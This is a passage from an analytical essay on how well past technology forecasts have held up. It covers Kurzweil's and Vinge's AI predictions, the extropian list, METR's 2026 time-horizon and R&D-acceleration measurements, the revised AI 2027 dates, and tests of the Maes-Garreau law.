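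The delay a grader allows matters most for software forecasts. The same post quotes his forecast that by 2019 people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. In 2019 a strict grader could have called this false because few people had heard of companion chatbots, but a generous one could have pointed to the word "beginning" and to Replika, a companion app launched two years earlier. By 2026 so many people talk to chatbots in these ways that hardly anyone would call the forecast foolish.

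A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Disappointment in the Future*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, also observed that many forecasts in the earlier set that were false in 2009 were by then coming true. A three-year delay hardly matters to someone who wanted to know which products to expect, but it is 30% of a ten-year forecast and could matter a great deal to someone who planned a business or a retirement around the date. If graders set no limit on how late a forecast can come true, they can never mark a forecast of something physically possible as false.

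Kurzweil also correctly predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did it in 1997. A fair list of his forecasts would include both this one and his 2001 forecast about lifespans, which failed badly, because including only one would give a misleading impression of his judgement.

Some statements about the future were not clearly offered as predictions. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a correspondent some possible events that were "not necessarily predictions". In one, collaborative filtering, which recommends products to people by comparing their tastes with those of others, "kills off the entire worldwide marketing industry". Recommendation software did become important, but companies such as Google and Facebook used software of this kind to build the largest advertising businesses in history. Neither outcome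 can fairly count for or against Yudkowsky's accuracy, because he had said in advance that he might not be predicting anything.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided several of these problems by fixing his list in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*). He grades himself, as Kurzweil did, but readers can compare each verdict with the original wording and see whether he has left out any failures.

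### Why easy forecasts say little about large ones

Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts. Ninety extend familiar trends and have a 90% chance each of being right, and the other ten predict upheavals that never come. This person can expect to be right about 81% of the time, but that score is no reason to believe their next prediction of an upheaval, because all the successes came from extending familiar trends.

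The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's comparison, at 100%. Luu attributes this to Caplan's habit of taking the other side of bad bets and mostly making very conservative predictions. Recognizing bad bets takes good judgement, but predicting the date of the first human-level AI is a quite different task.

Open Philanthropy discusses a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by the year 2000. Judges later found about 45% of these forecasts accurate, but Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought it hard to tell whether that was good, because nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation was. The judges agreed most about plain statements, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

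Armstrong claimed that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance for Kurzweil, but commenters asked how anyone could calculate chance for such forecasts. A sentence invented at random would almost always be false, and any adult could do better by predicting that most things would stay the same. One commenter proposed a better test, in which non-experts would say which of Kurzweil's new forecasts they believed, and graders would compare their record with Kurzweil's ten years later. Another remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at school when it came out and marking the forecasts he believed in the margins, and he thought he might still have the book at home.

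Agreeing or disagreeing with a forecast is easier than coming up with one. Many people in 1999 had a view on whether nanotechnology would soon be common, but few would have thought to ask whether computers in jewellery would form a network on the wearer's body. Kurzweil deserves some credit for raising such possibilities, even when his forecasts were wrong.

Counting forecasts one by one also exaggerates how much evidence they provide. As a commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out, someone could predict computer speed for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all the predictions would come true or fail together. Many of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 depended on chips getting smaller and cheaper. Their success is good evidence about chips, but much weaker evidence about whether biologists can stop ageing or programmers can create a mind in software, because those depend on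 discoveries that cheaper chips may not bring.

### What separated better forecasters from worse

Luu mainly wanted to find forecasting methods that work. He graded forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check, and all of them did badly. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, though he thought Dixon was much better on the big picture than the other futurists. He found no correct predictions from the designer Buckminster Fuller, but had only a few to grade. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, who wrote best-sellers about social trends, were mostly too vague to score. Luu found that when Toffler was specific, he tended to predict that a trend would continue just when it was about to stop.

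For comparison, Luu included people he remembered as having been right. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders gave no clear dates, but Luu thought they were uncannily good at predicting which technologies would matter.

The worse forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to subjects they knew only superficially. They seldom examined their past errors seriously, and often used a few selected successes to promote their next predictions. The better ones knew their subject deeply, had access to a lot of information about it and learned from their mistakes. Luu noticed that these differences agreed with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, most of which Luu read only after finishing his own grading.

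His main example of the first type is Kurzweil's claim that the exponential growth of computing power would itself speed up. Kurzweil based this on the shape of the growth curve. According to Luu, engineers at the time looked at what produced the growth and widely expected the extra speed to be temporary. They also knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop improving performance as much as it had, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered this. In his 1990 book, Kurzweil had also written that silicon chips use "insignificant amounts of electricity", but data centres now need a lot of it.

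In *PREDICTION*, Gregory Sullivan (1996) told the extropian list that many longtime members had probably seen predictions based on naive extrapolation. He called Moore's law one of the more successful rules of thumb, but inaccurate, because in its original form the number of elements on a chip doubled every 12 months, not every 18. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives a thousandfold increase, compared with a hundredfold increase at 18 months. He still highly recommended a 1961 article in which G. Harry Stine based his predictions on mathematics.

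Luu admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could have introduced several biases. He may have remembered people whose style of thinking he already admired. More importantly, looking only at successful experts can't show how many equally knowledgeable experts were wrong. He was also more generous to the Microsoft leaders than to Naisbitt and Toffler. He couldn't score any of them because their timing was vague, but he included only the Microsoft leaders among the good examples.

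Drexler does not fit Luu's conclusion well. He knew more about the theory of molecular machines than almost anyone and wrote a technical book on it, yet he came last of the seven in 1995. He probably lacked experience of the laboratory work that would set the pace, but that explanation means deep knowledge helps only when it covers whatever is likely to cause the delay.

### What the extropians foresaw

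The extropians' admirers can point to many achievements alongside the failed forecasts. When someone suggested that the community had broken up without directly accomplishing much, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute replied in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that its members had "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things".

There is a strong case that the forecasts about digital money were accurate. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, a catalogue entry for a 1993 issue, lists Hal Finney's article "Protecting privacy with electronic cash". The article described a scheme by the cryptographer David Chaum, in which a bank would sign digital banknotes without being able to trace who spent them. *Extropy* printed several more pieces on digital money in 1995. When Bitcoin appeared in 2009, Finney was among its first users and received the first payment.

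Unlike the system Finney had described, Bitcoin has no bank, because a network of computers keeps the record of who owns what. It also makes every payment public, so in this respect it protects privacy less than Chaum's banknotes would have. Finney and his colleagues were right that people would want electronic money outside government control, but the 1993 article did not predict how it would work.

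No one knows whether an extropian created Bitcoin, because its inventor used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. Tabarrok calls Finney, Szabo and another list member, Wei Dai, "all three of the likely candidates". A commenter on *A Double Feature on the Extropians* disagreed, citing evidence that the inventor was someone else, a British man. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the co-founder's claim, although Nakamoto did cite Dai's earlier proposal for digital money.

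Szabo's "Smart Contracts", from 1996, has held up very well. He proposed agreements written as computer programs that carry out their own terms, and programmers now use both the idea and the name. The magazine had also printed Hanson's proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, which he called "idea futures". Large prediction markets now exist, but most of the money in them is bet on sport and politics.

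Drexler, too, had a success outside nanotechnology. *Engines of Creation* described a worldwide system of linked documents in 1986, three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web. Drexler wanted links that worked in both directions, so that readers of a false claim could immediately find its refutations. The Web's links run one way, which may be one reason it did less for public debate than he had hoped.

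The claim about neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, is much weaker. Researchers had been building them since the 1950s, decades before the first issue of *Extropy*. The magazine deserves credit not for creating them but for choosing to explain them, in a seven-part series by Simon Levy, long before they became the basis of modern AI.

Any group that writes enough is likely to get something right, so the extropian email list's successes may partly reflect its huge number of messages. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* made a similar point about pulp science fiction, which was so plentiful and varied that readers could find a plausible "fit" for almost any later invention. This explanation is less convincing for digital money, because the magazine kept returning to the subject and several of the writers went on to design such systems themselves. Those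 writers knew the cryptography well, as Luu would have expected.

The extropians also began debating the dangers of AI unusually early. After reading the archive, Tabarrok was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern argument about AI and human extinction the list had already covered in 1996. The magazine gave the subject less prominence. None of the article titles that Reboil lists mentions the danger of AI, although one issue included a forum on automated police and defence systems, titled "Nanarchy".

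Joining a debate early also does not make someone right. In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, and he later became one of the best-known people warning against it.

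## How do the early AI forecasts look against the AI of 2026?

The main AI forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil are still open. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. AI has improved so fast that the 2029 and 2030 dates now look plausible. In November 2026, however, AI was still much weaker at work that depends on judgement than at tasks with clear answers. The best systems are neural networks trained on data, whereas many early forecasters expected hand-written programs or working models of the brain.

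### What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

Vinge wrote in the abstract of his 1993 paper, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and in the main text that its creation "will occur during the next thirty years". That period ended in 2023 without any such intelligence. He then gave the more careful forecast that people usually quote: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

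Vernor Vinge proposed no test for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and one of his four routes to it makes success easy to claim. He was willing to count computer users as superhuman if they became closely enough linked to their machines. But he also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If a clever person with a chatbot fulfils his forecast, then a clever person with a workstation had already fulfilled it in 1993, twelve years before the start of the period he predicted.

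The paper is mainly about "strong superhumanity", which Vinge distinguished from a human-like mind that merely runs fast. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He also expected the new minds to create still better ones and end the human era shortly afterwards. By that standard, the forecast had not come true by November 2026 and had about four years left.

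In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of a catastrophe. He described three futures without it: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival. If the Singularity didn't happen, he thought the most likely reason would be that people had never worked out how to write the software. AI that writes working software counts against that explanation, though progress could still stop for other reasons.

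In a Q&A about his 2005 book, Kurzweil said that people would have "the hardware and software to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s". His measure was the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the test by 2029.

Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules for the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message. The prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes terms under which each interview lasts two hours and only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as human as two of the three people.

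Clark (2026) claimed in *Human extinction outlook*, a post on the successor to the extropian list, that computers had "clearly" passed the Turing test by 2023. The best-known evidence comes from five-minute tests in 2025, in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The test in Kurzweil's bet lasts two hours, which gives a judge much more time to find a weakness, so Clark was too quick to call the matter settled. But Kurzweil may well win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, and by October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance.

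Winning the bet would not establish everything that people now attribute to the forecast. A biographical note in a later book by Kurzweil describes it as a prediction that computers would "reach human-level intelligence by 2029". The Turing test measures how well a machine imitates a person, and a machine could pass it and still be a poor scientist. As Clark noticed, a modern chatbot can give itself away by being too fast, too knowledgeable and too polite, so it might have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

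### Where the year 2045 came from

Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and said that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he got there:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
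2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much. Each year's new computers will therefore provide about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. A year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

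Nothing in the calculation justifies the figure of a billion. Kurzweil thought matching all human brains, in the early 2030s, would not change people's lives profoundly enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts found it unclear why the later events would be a profound transformation but the earlier ones would not.

The calculation also assumes very fast growth in the computing that $1,000 buys. Between steps 1 and 4, that amount grows a billionfold in about 14 years, doubling every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shorten. If it had stayed at a year, the same calculation would have put the Singularity in the early 2060s.

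By the mid-2040s, anyone will be able to check how much computing $1,000 buys. But people could easily disagree about whether a "profound and disruptive transformation" has taken place, and Kurzweil gave no test for it.

### How capable is AI in 2026?

METR, a non-profit research group, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50% or to 80%, which it calls the model's time horizon. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

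*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, they double about every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly shifting computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep doing so for long.

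The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests, has risen at a similar rate. Naam reports that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which publishes the index, put its recent growth at about 14 points a year. That equals nearly three doublings a year, or about one every four months. However, both measures rely on the same kind of evidence, tasks that researchers can mark as right or wrong.

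By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its estimates of time horizons longer than 16 hours at 50% success were unreliable because few of its tasks took people that long. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

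The models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The superhuman intelligence Vinge described would need to be good at such work, because designing a better mind involves deciding which questions are worth asking.

Tenfold increases in time horizon also don't all require the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A system could therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, but needed a much larger one to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on METR's chart may thus hide changes in the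 speed of progress. This doesn't favour the sceptics, since the recent doublings were all beyond 30 minutes and would have required larger improvements.

Naam's main objection is that all these charts exaggerate what AI does at work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models succeed at tasks that their own staff give them:

| Tasks completed 80% of the time | Length of task |
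|---|---|
| METR's test tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours |
| Work inside OpenAI, with Naam's adjustments | About 16 minutes |
| Work inside Google | About 9 minutes |

Even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates that the horizons people infer from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR bases its lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold.

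If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the tests by less than two years at one doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, forecasts based on test scores will be wrong by many years. The objection is serious, but four months at one company are not enough to establish a trend.

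### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI, so the best evidence would come from inside the companies that build it. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing and staff. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

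METR considered the estimate very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Lorica says this figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. The drop would make sense if some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, as Naam believes.

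METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR saw the company's internal data, which makes its view on computing power more credible, but "other inputs" could also include staff and training data.

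Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who argued that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company to the same extent. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

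In September, Anthropic had said that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. This is closer to METR's finding than it sounds. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's published estimates had already reached at least 1.5 times for one model and about 1.7 times for another, and METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

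If the pace stays doubled until the end of 2030, the last four years of Vinge's forecast period will contain about eight years of progress at the old rate, which is a lot but not an explosion. Yudkowsky's failed calculation for 2021 assumed that AIs would do the work themselves. METR reports that AI at Anthropic mostly assists human researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. A single doubling could be the start of a feedback loop or the one-off benefit of a very good tool. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident and had changed its mind several times.

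### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took less than twenty. Experts have continued to make similar errors, even with much more evidence.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6%, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute found that the median expert on its panel was probably still underestimating AI progress.

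Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect record in Luu's comparison, had done well by betting against dramatic change, but he may also have underestimated how fast AI was changing. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question, that no AI would get an A on five of six of Caplan's economics exams before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the exam that an earlier chatbot had nearly failed.

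In larger surveys, experts have moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two outcomes are so similar that the 69-year gap between their 2023 dates suggests many of the researchers had no settled view. The paper also notes that wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

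Some people much closer to the field underestimated progress too. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Greenblatt was cautious about that year even though he expects AI to become extremely powerful.

Critics can quote such failures as selectively as they quote those of the extropians. The Institute's results are stronger evidence because it chose its questions before anyone knew the answers. The successes that surprised these forecasters were on tasks whose answers someone can check, namely Go, Olympiad problems and most exam questions. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness at METR's open-ended tasks. Sceptics have a much better case on open-ended tasks, although they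 should say which ones they expect AI to fail, and until when.

### AI 2027 and its revised dates

The best-known recent forecast of very fast change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superhuman AI arrives by about the end of that year. The scenario had some credibility because Kokotajlo's earlier story about AI up to 2026 had held up well.

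AI 2027's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress it forecast between April 2025 and late 2027 would take until the first half of 2029. In April 2026 Clark told the list that the authors now expected the Singularity between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They deserve credit for grading their predictions so soon and changing their dates, especially since the original date was in the title.

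Evidence from November 2026 is mixed. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. Naam finds that the real research tasks AI could complete were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Both could be right, because AI that reliably completes only short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. They disagree about whether AI will soon be able to complete long tasks.

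Other forecasters also expect AGI within the next few years. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years, or about 2029. Sarma and colleagues, who define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better, report that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading laboratories, expect it within one to four years. They think the agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power strengthens the case for earlier dates. I would give that agreement less weight, since the people behind all three follow the same news. Sarma and colleagues also admit that few forecasts in the field are old enough to check.

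The conversation on the old extropians' list has not changed much. Russell Standish replied to Clark that AGI, which he did not define, probably existed already, but that the Singularity was at least ten years away and perhaps twenty. He pointed out that Kurzweil's date was still 19 years off.

### Has AI vindicated the early forecasters?

Early forecasters were right that machines would do much of what people then considered the work of educated minds, and that this might happen within their readers' lifetimes. Many of their critics thought this absurd. But the extropians and their allies proposed dates for superhuman AI ranging from 2004 to the 2040s. Unless it takes much longer than any of them thought, one or two of those dates will be close to the truth, so the forecasters who gave them should get credit only if their reasons were also good.

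Kurzweil's hardware forecasts had mixed results. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around the end of the decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. His forecast that $1,000 would buy the same speed by 2020 was wrong, but companies still obtained enormous amounts of computing power by spending billions of dollars on chips.

Kurzweil was less accurate about the software. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, his 2029 forecast relied on researchers having reverse-engineered the human brain. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models of every part of the brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists have nothing close to that. Engineers instead trained networks to predict text and then rewarded them for good answers, without first understanding how people think. Neural networks were loosely inspired by the brain, and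 Kurzweil did say that studying it would add to AI's methods rather than replace them. But he did not expect machines to learn to write essays while the mind was still so poorly understood.

Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a hand-designed seed AI, and Moravec expected it to come from robots that would learn their other skills before they learned to reason. Instead, AI became good at mathematics and programming while robots still struggled with housework.

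Vinge's forecast holds up better because he made fewer specific claims. He allowed for several routes, and he expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He suggested that the breakthrough might surprise the researchers, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He was joking, but the line fairly describes how engineers train a neural network. His flexibility also makes his reasoning harder to test, since almost any kind of superhuman intelligence would have fitted it.

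The forecasters who relied on hardware were right that computing power was important. Training a modern network takes an enormous amount of computing, so cheap chips mattered more than the ingenious designs Yudkowsky was counting on. The forecasters could therefore use the trend in computing power as a reasonable guide to when researchers could start building such systems, though they couldn't tell from estimates of the brain's speed when the systems would match people.

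If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, his reasoning for a Singularity in 2045 will be no more reliable, though many people would take the date more seriously. He based 2045 on the price of computing and an arbitrary factor of a billion. The Singularity might come long before then if trained networks could do all the work of AI researchers, and much later or not at all if they stayed weak at judgement.

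## Do past failures make the next prediction less likely?

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. These failures are a good reason to distrust the methods behind the predictions, but a much weaker reason to think that human-level AI is still far away. They are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the forecasters knew one another and reasoned alike. Someone who knew only that 70 years of research had not produced human-level AI might put the chance for the next ten years at about 12%, though that figure depends heavily on what one counts.

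### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for Yudkowsky's institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the checks of Kurzweil's forecasts, reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
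- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If several experts had answered, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

These rules can count a cautious forecast as failed before its range ends. They would turn Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, which has passed, although the range has four years left. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also points out that Armstrong's rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though people probably mean much the same by both.

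The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala had expected this, because experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever built a human-level AI from which forecasters could learn. The two also distinguished problems that take "grind", meaning a lot of ordinary work, from those that take "insight". A manager can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, which takes grind, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem, which takes insight. Forecasters who infer a date from computer speed are treating AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often gave no reason for doing so.

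The paper also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Katja Grace found the error when she noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The pair had used a column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. It separated predictions based on expert intuition, the predictor's own or someone else's, from all the others. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups, so the paper had partly compared these people with themselves.

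Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said that sharing the data had let someone catch the error. He argued that the main conclusion, that experts are poor at predicting AI, still held because the experts contradicted one another, many had already been wrong, and the task gives them little chance to learn. That seems right, although the first two reasons apply to forecasters in general and do not show that expertise is useless.

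When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, the groups did differ. The last column of this table comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which covers only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
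| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more, or because only people who already thought AI was near would choose to work on it. The numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The groups in the last column were also small, with only 6 to 16 members each.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each with the year the person making it would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All*, the years matched in every case, so each person was predicting that the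 technology would arrive just in time to save them.

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which also credits the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall within that point. This claim is much weaker than what Maes had reported. A 20-year-old's prediction of a cure for ageing in ten years fits Kelly's law but not her pattern.

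Maes never wrote up her talk or kept her data, so nobody can check it. Kelly therefore had a researcher compile a new list of Singularity predictions. In about half the cases, the forecaster expected the Singularity within his own lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. Even with such a generous lifespan, about half hardly supports a law about most predictions.

The list also had serious errors. It gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, the early end of a range that ran to 2020. It gave 2004 for Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond. It gave 2045 for Kurzweil, although he expected medicine to start outpacing ageing long before then. If the motive is to avoid death, the earlier date is the one that matters. Critics also noticed that the list left out well-known people who expected superhuman AI only after their own deaths. People who think the Singularity is more than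 a century away have little reason to announce a date, so any list of announcements will contain too few of them.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict version of the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would have fallen within a ten-year window by chance.

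AI Impacts used a different test on the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates and some other entries from the data. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old only about ten. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, so age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts.

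The forecasts of the 1990s do not fit the strict law either. At 17, Yudkowsky gave a date of 2021, when he would be in his early forties. Kurzweil predicted that by 2011, when he would be 63, people would be gaining more than a year of life every year. He now expects this when he is 84, which fits the law much better, but he reached that date by postponing an earlier one.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests the law might still hold for technologies that would directly save the forecaster's life. Copying a mind into a computer might do that, whereas human-level AI by itself would not. This would explain why Maes found a pattern that did not appear in later tests on AI. It also means those tests cannot rule out wishful thinking in life-extension forecasts. To check for that, someone would have to collect the data that Maes threw away.

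### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make forecasters' work seem important, but far enough away that they will retire before anyone can prove them wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they had labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The mistaken labels don't affect the total of 34 out of 95, or 36%. This is a noticeable cluster, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

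A forecaster can keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away without acting in bad faith. Suppose a radioactive atom has a half-life of 20 years. However long it has already lasted, it has an even chance of decaying within the next 20 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the same point about AI, that a reasonable person's probabilities can look the same after time has passed. But AI, unlike the atom, has changed enormously in the meantime. A forecaster who gave the same number of years in 2020 as in 1990 would have to believe that nothing in between had brought human-level AI any closer.

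Surveys of AI researchers show that a predicted date can get closer. In 2016, according to *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, or 45 years away. By the 2023 survey it was 2047, or 24 years away. If the date had stayed 45 years away, it would have moved seven years later between the surveys, but it moved 14 years earlier.

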